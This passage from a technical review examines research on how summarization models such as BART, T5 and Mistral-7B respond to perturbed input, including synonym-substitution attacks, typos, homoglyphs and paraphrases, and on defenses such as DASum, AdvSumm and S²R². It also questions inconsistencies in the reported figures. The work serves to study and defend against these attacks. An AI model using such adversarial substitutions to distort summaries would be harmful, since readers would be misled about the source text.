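- For BART on Multi-News, the table gives 20.2% for moving a sentence, 11.6% for sentences in homoglyphs and 13.8% for paraphrases. The text assigns the same three numbers differently, with 20.2% for paraphrases and 11.6% for moving a sentence.
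- Robustsumm's software page describes "sentence reorder" as rearranging the words in a sentence and "document reorder" as rearranging the sentences in a document. If the experiments used those versions, the chatbots' large losses would not measure the effect of moving an intact sentence or document.
- The appendix describes testing the chatbots on Multi-News only, but the results table also lists them on Multi-XScience.

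None of these would explain the gap between BART's 36.2% and GPT-3.5's 87.3%. A larger concern is that the paper doesn't report how long the chatbots' summaries were or what instructions they received. A longer summary has room for more sentences, so it would be more likely to keep an altered one.

### ROUGE scores with a constant gap

Thota and Nilizadeh also report ROUGE-1 for the three older models, on a scale of 0 to 1. BART's score on Multi-News fell from 0.325 to 0.274 with synonyms and to 0.151 with whole-word homoglyphs. They report no ROUGE scores for the chatbots.

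A table in the appendix gives the scores for only those summaries that kept the altered opening. It has 66 values, one for each combination of six model-dataset pairs and eleven changes. Every value equals the corresponding score for all summaries minus a constant. The constant is exactly 0.03 for each of the seven changes to letters or words, and exactly 0.12 for each of the four changes to sentences or documents. Three rows from BART on Multi-News show the pattern:

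| Change | All summaries | Summaries that kept the opening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter deleted | 0.172 | 0.142 | 0.03 |
| Synonyms | 0.274 | 0.244 | 0.03 |
| First document moved | 0.190 | 0.070 | 0.12 |

Separate measurements would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The summaries that kept the opening are a different subset for each model and each change, from 9% to 44% of the total, so the differences should vary. The paper doesn't explain why they don't.

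T5 scored 0.12 on Multi-News after the first document was moved, so subtracting 0.12 gives a score of zero. Taken literally, this means that T5's summaries that kept the opening shared no words with the human-written summaries of the same news.

The values also imply something odd about quality. When the first document moved, BART kept its opening in 10.9% of summaries, and those scored 0.07. For the average of all summaries to be 0.19, the rest must have scored about 0.205:

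$$\frac{0.19 - 0.109 \times 0.07}{0.891} \approx 0.205$$

Summaries without the opening would then have scored nearly three times as high as summaries with it, although moving a document corrupts no text. These higher scores would contradict Thota and Nilizadeh, who present the loss of the opening as a loss of quality.

It is unclear from the constant gap whether one table or both are wrong, and the gap doesn't directly affect the inclusion rates. But until someone recalculates the ROUGE scores from the original summaries, they shouldn't count as independent evidence of how much the attacks harmed quality, which leaves the inclusion rates as the only evidence for the chatbots' robustness.

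### A larger model in a 2026 test

The chatbots in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report newer measurements in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, but not of newer chatbots. They tested BART-base, T5-base and Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, after fine-tuning all three with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

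One study altered its test articles in three ways. The first swapped letters within words and deleted some words, the second replaced selected words with synonyms, and the third used a paraphrasing model to rewrite the text. The study doesn't report how many words were changed. It measured the relative change in ROUGE-L between clean and altered articles.

Every model in the study was trained for robustness, so there is no ordinary fine-tuned model for comparison. Like R3F, SMART penalizes changes in output when the input vectors shift slightly, but it chooses the shifts adversarially instead of at random. The paper's own method, S²R², divides each summary into segments and penalizes the segments whose meaning drifts most, because a summary can stay similar overall while one name or conclusion changes.

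The table shows the size of the change in ROUGE-L. PubMed is a collection of biomedical articles.

| Model and test set | Training | Typos and deletions | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, CNN/DailyMail | R3F | 9.5% | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| | SMART | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| | S²R² | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| T5-base, PubMed | R3F | 12.7% | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| | SMART | 5.1% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
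| | S²R² | 32.3% | 15.9% | – |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed | R3F | 8.9% | 5.7% | 24.2% |
| | SMART | 8.9% | 5.9% | 22.2% |
| | S²R² | 8.0% | 5.5% | 9.0% |

Mistral-7B wasn't clearly more robust than the much smaller T5-base. With R3F, it lost less performance than T5-base to typing errors, but more to synonyms and more than twice as much to paraphrases. With SMART, it lost more in all three tests. This is some evidence that size alone doesn't explain the chatbots' advantage, though Mistral-7B is small compared with leading models and was pretrained differently from T5.

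On CNN/DailyMail, the BART-based R3F lost 6.1% of its ROUGE-L when words were replaced with ordinary synonyms, compared with 15% under SummAttacker. A smaller loss is expected, since Li and colleagues don't mention searching for the most damaging words. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable without the number of changed words, and SummAttacker's test may have used a larger version of BART.

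Summaries can also change substantially while their average score barely moves. After paraphrasing, the ROUGE-L of BART with S²R² on CNN/DailyMail changed by only 0.6%. But the edit distance between its summaries of the clean and paraphrased articles was 0.89, which means that nearly nine words in ten had to change to turn one summary into the other. The new summaries matched the references about as well on average, but they might omit a particular fact that a reader relied on.

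T5-base with S²R² shows the reverse, which is harder to explain. Typing errors changed only about 8% of the words in its summaries, but its ROUGE-L fell by almost a third. The paper suggests that large ROUGE losses may partly reflect valid rewording. For rewording to explain this drop, nearly every changed word would have to be one that had matched the reference.

The paper also reports that S²R² reduced BART's average loss on CNN/DailyMail by 81% compared with SMART, to 0.0012 from 0.0064. But the three changes listed for S²R², 0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.0057, average 0.0026. The average is exactly 0.0012 if the first two were gains that partly offset the loss from paraphrasing. In that case, the average size of the change, whether gain or loss, was about 60% smaller than SMART's. Both methods were so stable in this test that the difference has little practical importance.

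*Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues) proposes a test for language models that summarize without fine-tuning on example summaries. The test finds the sentences that contribute most to an ideal summary, paraphrases only those and compares results on the original and altered articles. It resembles Li and Liu's attack on PEGASUS and avoids misspellings and dictionary synonyms.

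Thota and Nilizadeh did not test chatbots on Gigaword or CNN/DailyMail, and the 2026 study used only BART-base on CNN/DailyMail. Neither study included a frontier model from 2026. The chatbots' results are a reason to expect such a model to tolerate typing errors and synonyms on those test sets, but neither study measured this.

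## Why the models fail and how far training on perturbed text repairs them

Chen and colleagues attribute BART's failures under SummAttacker to two problems. The attack replaces common words with rarer ones, which BART handles less well, and the effect of the change grows inside the decoder, which makes the summary worse. They designed DASum, their more robust summarizer, to address both problems. Their evidence for these explanations comes from 50 and 20 examples, all of them attacked inputs, with no harmlessly changed inputs for comparison.

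### Are rare words to blame?

In 50 cases where the attack made the summary worse, the substitutes were on average four times rarer than the words they replaced. Chen and colleagues take this as verifying their conjecture. They don't say which text they counted the words in or give the ratio for substitutions that did no harm.

Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the factor of four has much to do with the failures, because swapping words for synonyms tends to introduce rarer words anyway. Suppose writers use one of two synonyms four times as often as the other, so that 80% of the occurrences are the common word. Swapping every occurrence for its partner makes the word four times rarer in 80% of cases and four times more common in 20%. The typical (geometric mean) substitute is $4^{0.8-0.2} = 2.3$ times rarer than the original, even though the swaps were not chosen to make a model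 fail.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that substitutes in attacks on classifiers were also consistently rarer than the original words. This held across attacks and datasets, even excluding substitutes that never occurred in the training data.

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) compares attacks that changed the decision of a film review classifier with attacks that failed, including 170 attempts by people. This comparison is missing for summarizers. The next table converts the paper's average differences in log frequency into ratios.

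| Source of the substitutes | Times rarer, successful attacks | Times rarer, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| BAE (substitutes from BERT) | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| People | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Successful attacks did not use rarer words than failed ones. People also fooled the classifier with substitutes that were hardly rarer than the originals. Their success depended more on which words they replaced, and had a correlation of 0.26 with how much the classifier relied on those words.

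This doesn't rule out an effect of rarity, because both columns contain words an attacker picked to do harm. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, avoided that selection by substituting words at random to make two versions of each film review, one with rarer wording and one with more common wording. The classifiers did about as well on the common version as on the original, but worse on the rare one. So rare wording seems to worsen classifiers' performance, though it doesn't determine which attacks succeed.

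Lu and colleagues also counted sequences of words, since a common word can be part of a rare phrase. In one example, an attack changes "impressed" to "stunning" in a review that says children will "be impressed by" a film. "Stunning" occurs 22 times in the training data and "impressed" only 6 times, but "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur. Across six attacks, 91% of the adversarial examples had rarer words on average than the original texts, and 94% had rarer word pairs.

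Rare phrases could explain more of SummAttacker's effect than rare words do. "Party" is common in political news, so the word's rarity can hardly explain why BART failed on the Obama sentence. At most, "party's economic policies" is a rarer phrase than "government's economic policies".

A direct test of whether rare words cause a summarizer's errors would use two versions of each article, with the same word replaced by a rare substitute in one and a common substitute in the other. Raters would have to consider the two substitutes equally close in meaning to the original word. If rarity is the cause, summaries of the versions with rare substitutes should contain more false statements.

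### Words that occur together

Chen and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for summaries that contained an unexpected word. Usually, the word was one that often appeared together with the substitute. For example, "party" appeared with "gop" six times as often as "government" did.

If the six is a ratio of raw counts, it may even understate the association. With $N(w)$ for the number of texts that contain a word,

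$$\frac{P(\text{gop} \mid \text{party})}{P(\text{gop} \mid \text{government})} = 6 \times \frac{N(\text{government})}{N(\text{party})}$$

If "government" appeared in twice as many texts as "party", a text containing "party" would be 12 times as likely to mention "gop" as one containing "government".

However, "GOP" stands for "Grand Old Party", so its strong association with "party" is unsurprising. "Democratic" must also occur with "party" very often, and would have been correct in a sentence about Obama. An explanation of the error would have to account for why BART wrote "gop" instead. Chen and colleagues give numbers for only this example, and they don't report how often a substitute was as strongly associated with a word that BART did not write.

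Attacks on classifiers produce a similar pattern. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* found that the inserted words often had a higher relative frequency in an incorrect class than in the correct one. For example, a word typical of technology stories may push a political story toward the technology label.

A test of names gives better evidence that such associations cause false statements in summaries. *AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025) used articles about people in which the name changes but the other biographical details stay the same. BART called the same footballer Indian when his name was Ram Gupta and Vietnamese when it was Minh Nguyen. Since only the name had changed, it must have prompted the nationality. BART gave a nationality that contradicted the article in 5.6% of cases overall and in 13.4% of cases for the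 Asian group.

The same method would work for "gop". A researcher could replace "government" with several words in turn and check whether "gop" appears more often with the words more strongly associated with it. The researcher could also retrain the model without the texts that contain both "party" and "gop", though this would take more compute. If the association causes the error, the error should then become less frequent.

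### Drift inside the decoder

An early error in a summary can lead to more, and Chen and colleagues suspected that attacked inputs make this worse. They ran BART on 20 documents and their attacked versions and measured the Euclidean distance between the paired decoder states. The average distance was 1.8 in the first layer and 2.5 in the last.

These numbers measure how the difference changes from one layer to the next, but errors build up from one word to the next, so the numbers don't directly test the suspicion. The difference could grow through the layers at every word without growing over the course of the summary.

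The significance of the rise from 1.8 to 2.5 also depends on the length of the state vectors. If their average length were 10 in the first layer and 14 in the last, the distance would be about 18% of the length in both, so it would not have grown in relative terms. Chen and colleagues don't report the lengths, the spread across the 20 cases or the distance that a harmless edit causes.

Even a real increase might result from the bad summary rather than cause it. The last layer's state determines the probabilities of the next word, so if the attack changes the summary, those states have to differ. If BART was also reading its own earlier words, those words differed between versions, which would move the states further apart.

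Controlling the decoder's input would separate these effects. In one run, the researcher would give the decoder the same reference words for both versions of the document, so that any difference in the states comes from the encoder. In a second run, the decoder would continue from its own words. Drift caused by accumulating errors should grow from word to word only in the second run, and it should be largest for the summaries that worsened most.

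### How DASum learns

Chen and colleagues built DASum by fine-tuning the pretrained BART-large model with extra versions of each training example. In some versions they altered the text, and in others they altered states inside the decoder.

For each document $x$ with reference summary $y$, they used SummAttacker to make an altered document $\hat{x}$. They also added misspellings to the training documents, described as "30% natural human errors", which probably means 30% of the words. The model learned to write the same reference summary from both versions:

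$$\mathcal{L}_o = -\log P(y \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{L}_e = -\log P(y \mid \hat{x})$$

Training on perturbed documents paired with their original summaries teaches the model to ignore a substitution whether or not it changes the meaning. If an attack replaces "wildfire" with "bonfire" in a training document, training still rewards the model for writing "wildfire" in the summary.

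The next step alters what the decoder reads. During ordinary training, the decoder reads the correct previous words of the reference. DASum also makes soft pseudo-tokens from the decoder's own predictions, as SSTIA does. With $l_t$ for the decoder's scores at position $t$, $W$ for the table of word embeddings and $T$ for a setting called the temperature,

$$\hat{y}_t = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{l_t}{T}\right) W$$

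The temperature controls how much the less likely words count in this weighted average of embeddings. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$, the setting for Gigaword, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the pseudo-token mixes all three embeddings. At $T = 0.1$, the setting for CNN/DailyMail, the first word gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The pseudo-token on CNN/DailyMail is therefore usually close to the embedding of the model's best guess.

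The decoder then processes both the correct words and the pseudo-tokens up to a randomly chosen layer $k$. There the method mixes the two sets of states:

$$\tilde{h}^k = \lambda h^k + (1 - \lambda)\hat{h}^k$$

Here $h^k$ comes from the correct words, $\hat{h}^k$ comes from the pseudo-tokens, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The remaining layers continue from the mixture, and the model again learns to predict the reference:

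$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\log P(y \mid x, \hat{y})$$

SSTIA mixes only the word embeddings, before the first layer. Chen and colleagues expect mixing in deeper layers to give more varied meanings. They also state that the mixed states behave like those from an attacked document, but this is an assumption. The pseudo-tokens in this term come from predictions on $x$, so they do not reflect how an attack changes the decoder.

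The last part penalizes the model if its predictions on the clean example differ from those on the altered versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = D_{KL}\big(P(y \mid x) \,\|\, P(y \mid x, \hat{y})\big) + D_{KL}\big(P(y \mid x) \,\|\, P(y \mid \hat{x})\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. R3F has a similar penalty for random noise. Chen and colleagues call their penalty bidirectional, although the formula measures each difference in only one direction.

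The training loss adds all four parts with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_o + \mathcal{L}_e + \mathcal{L}_d + \mathcal{L}_c$$

The paper omits the minus signs from the first three terms. This must be a mistake, because minimizing the terms as printed would make the reference summary less probable. Training took about four hours on Gigaword and eight on CNN/DailyMail.

### What the training achieved

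DASum scored higher than all four existing summarizers on attacked inputs. On CNN/DailyMail, its ROUGE-1 was 42.17, compared with 37.49 for SSTIA, the next best, and 36.45 for BART. The table shows the results on attacked Gigaword inputs, including those for versions of DASum that Chen and colleagues trained without one of the terms.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 35.23 | 15.64 | 32.52 |
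| SSTIA | 36.55 | 16.90 | 33.25 |
| DASum | 38.15 | 18.53 | 35.31 |
| DASum without $\mathcal{L}_e$ (attacked documents) | 36.71 | 18.17 | 34.01 |
| DASum without $\mathcal{L}_d$ (mixed decoder states) | 37.36 | 18.31 | 34.64 |
| DASum without $\mathcal{L}_c$ (consistency) | 37.21 | 18.30 | 34.32 |

Measured against BART's published clean scores, DASum recovered 72% of the ROUGE-1 that BART lost on Gigaword and 74% on CNN/DailyMail. The training also halved the ROUGE-2 loss on Gigaword, from 4.45 points for BART to 2.22 for DASum. DASum's loss implies a clean score of 20.75, slightly above BART's 20.09, so the training doesn't seem to have harmed its performance on clean text.

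Of the parts of DASum's training, the attacked documents mattered most to its ROUGE-1 score. Removing the training term for these documents lowered the score by 1.44 points, compared with 0.94 for the consistency term and 0.79 for the mixed states. The three drops add up to 3.17 points, close to DASum's full lead of 2.92 over BART.

The ROUGE-2 results are different. DASum leads BART by 2.89 points, but removing any single term lowers its score by only 0.22 to 0.36. Either the terms have much the same effect, so that two can make up for a missing third, or most of the gain comes from something all the versions share, possibly the misspellings in the training text. Chen and colleagues don't report results for BART fine-tuned on misspelled text alone, which would settle the question.

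Removing $\mathcal{L}_e$ may also not fully remove the attacked documents from training, because $\mathcal{L}_c$ contains $P(y \mid \hat{x})$ too. The 1.44 points could then understate those documents' contribution.

Chen and colleagues also use DASum's success to support their explanations. The ratio of uncommon to common words was 30% higher in the augmented training data, and they regard this as direct verification that more varied training text makes a summarizer robust. But the higher ratio is evidence only that the training text changed as intended. DASum's gain in robustness could equally come from training on altered documents of any kind.

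Lu and colleagues ran a closer test of the rare-word explanation on classifiers. Their training method represents each word as a weighted average of its synonyms' embeddings. The usual version uses gradients to shift the weights toward synonyms that raise the loss. For this test, they shifted the weights toward rarer words or rarer word pairs instead, without using the loss. The table gives the average accuracy of three classifiers under three attacks.

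| Training | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.7% | 59.1% |
| Gradient chooses the synonyms | 68.2% | 86.1% |
| Rarer words | 67.8% | 84.4% |
| Rarer word pairs | 69.3% | 85.5% |

Training on rare wording protected the classifiers about as well as training on the most harmful wording found by gradient search, and it reduced accuracy on clean film reviews less. One classifier's clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 87.6% after training on rarer word pairs, compared with 83.8% after gradient-based training. This makes rarity a more plausible cause of the models' failures, but exposure to the synonyms themselves may explain part of the protection, since every defense trained on the same synonym lists that the attacks used.

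The decoder states also became more stable. In the last layer, the distance between clean and attacked states was 1.9 for DASum and 2.5 for BART. This fits the drift explanation, but the distance would also be smaller if DASum's encoder had learned to ignore substitutions. The comparison again depends on the length of each model's vectors.

### Tested on the kinds of change it had practiced

Chen and colleagues trained DASum on SummAttacker's substitutions and on natural misspellings, then tested it on the same two kinds of change, so their results don't establish that it is robust in general. The heaviest noise in the test altered about 35% of the tokens, not much more than the 30% used in training. BART and SSTIA had no such training, so the comparison shows that the training helps but doesn't isolate the benefit of DASum's design.

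The paper also doesn't report running SummAttacker again on the finished DASum. If the test reused inputs made on BART, the score of 38.15 shows only how DASum handles words chosen to harm BART, and a new attack could expose weaknesses specific to DASum.

A new attack should also test each candidate by running DASum on it. This kind of training can make gradients unreliable for finding harmful words even when those words still damage the summary, so an attack that relies on gradients might fail against a model that is still vulnerable.

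Part of the gain may come from restoring the expected word, as when DASum replaced "bonfire" with "wildfire". To distinguish this from real robustness, researchers would need to test substitutions that deliberately change a fact, with new reference summaries to match. A robust model's summary should contain the new fact.

Tests on unfamiliar changes, such as paraphrased sentences, homoglyphs or stray code, would also be informative. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only word changes, and that robustness to altered sentences or documents is a separate matter.

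### Changing vectors instead of words

Other methods alter the model's internal vectors during training and never produce an altered text. AdvSumm, the method of Gupta and colleagues, does this between the encoder and the decoder. The encoder turns the document into vectors $e_x$, the decoder predicts the summary, and the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ shows how to make the prediction worse. AdvSumm then moves the vectors in that direction:

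$$e'_x = e_x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_x}\right)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient in each dimension, so every number in the vector moves by the same amount, $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a vector of (0.50, −0.20) and a gradient of (0.03, −0.80) give (0.51, −0.21). The decoder then runs again on the altered vectors, and the resulting loss trains the encoder and decoder together.

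One gradient step finds a bad direction in which to alter the vectors, but not necessarily the worst. Gupta and colleagues claim that the altered vectors must give the worst summary possible within that distance, which would be true if the loss were linear.

They aimed to reduce bias and did not test synonyms or misspellings, but their test of names also changes a small part of the input and checks for false words in the summary. The table shows how often each model gave a nationality that contradicted the article, and its ROUGE-1 score on ordinary XSum articles. Back-translation means the training data also included articles translated into German and back.

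| Model and training | Wrong nationality | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary | 5.61% | 43.45 |
| BART, back-translation | 3.96% | 41.91 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 1.76% | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5, ordinary | 0.76% | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.72% | 37.86 |

AdvSumm removed more than two thirds of BART's errors, which is evidence that training on altered vectors can weaken a false association. But it lowered ROUGE-1 on clean text by 3.4 points, nearly as large a drop as SummAttacker caused for BART on Gigaword. Gupta and colleagues say that summary quality was not compromised, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

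The choice of model mattered more than the training method. With ordinary fine-tuning, Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions on many tasks, made less than half as many errors as BART did with AdvSumm, and the two models' ROUGE-1 scores were nearly the same. AdvSumm lowered Flan-T5's error rate by only 0.04 points.

A second experiment, on politically slanted news, shows how strongly the results depend on $\epsilon$. Its bias score is the total emotional intensity of the words in a summary.

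| $\epsilon$ (Flan-T5) | ROUGE-1 | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81 | 3.26 |
| 0.001 | 44.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 0.45 |

The model with the lowest bias score wrote summaries that hardly matched the references. Because the score is a sum over words, a short or empty summary gets a low score, so the fall from 3.26 to 0.84 may partly reflect lost content. AdvSumm didn't stop the model from inventing facts. In one printed example, the summary of a church shooting adds that three people were wounded, which the article doesn't mention.

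Two earlier methods had a goal closer to DASum's, to keep summaries true to their source. *FRSUM* (2022) trains a summarizer to resist adversarial examples aimed at the facts in a summary, and also perturbs the model's internal states in ways related to those facts. *Precisely the Point* (2022) adds two kinds of adversarial examples to the fine-tuning of BART and reports more faithful and more informative summaries. This second method needs about four times the computing time and 1.7 times the memory of ordinary fine-tuning, because each batch takes three extra forward passes and one extra backward pass.

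### Does the protection carry over to new text?

S²R², the 2026 method that penalizes the parts of a summary whose meaning drifts most, is the newest of these defenses. Li and colleagues split the summary into segments, usually at punctuation marks. They match the segments computed from a clean document with those from its altered version, and measure each segment's drift $d_u$ by the cosine between their vectors. With $\bar{d}$ for the average drift of the $U$ segments, the penalty is

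$$\bar{d} + \frac{\ln\left(e^{\beta d_1} + e^{\beta d_2} + \dots + e^{\beta d_U}\right)}{\beta}$$

The second term is close to the largest drift when $\beta$ is high. With three segments and $\beta = 10$, the penalty is 0.51 if each segment drifts by 0.2. If two drift by 0.05 and one by 0.5, the average is still 0.2, but the penalty rises to 0.70. A single changed name or number therefore adds more to the penalty than the same amount of drift spread over the whole summary. Another term in the loss limits how far fine-tuning can move the model's attention layers from their pretrained state.

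Unlike Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues also tested whether robustness learned on one dataset holds on another. The table shows how much BART-base's ROUGE-L changed when they altered the test articles.

| Trained on / tested on | Training | Typos and deletions | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum / XSum | R3F | 3.2% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| | SMART | 1.1% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| | S²R² | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
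| CNN/DailyMail / PubMed | R3F | 9.5% | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| | SMART | 1.4% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| | S²R² | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| XSum / CNN/DailyMail | R3F | 4.5% | 3.6% | 36.3% |
| | SMART | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| | S²R² | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

S²R² handled paraphrases best in all three settings, and its stability carried over from news to biomedical articles. On XSum, it did worse than SMART with typing errors and synonyms. Synonyms caused similarly small changes for both methods in all three settings, so the advantage of S²R² is mainly with paraphrases.

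S²R² trains on text altered by typing errors, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, and the transfer tests made the same kinds of change to new documents. SMART and R3F alter only vectors during training, so they do not train a model on altered text. The BART model compared with DASum was not trained on altered text either. None of the test changes came from an attack that searched for the most harmful words.

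A poor summarizer can also show only a small change in ROUGE-L. For example, a model that wrote the same bland summary for every article would show no change. Li and colleagues report that performance on clean text stayed competitive, but their results tables list only relative changes, not ROUGE scores on clean text. They did not test whether the segment penalty or the limit on fine-tuning provides the protection, and they leave those experiments for later work.
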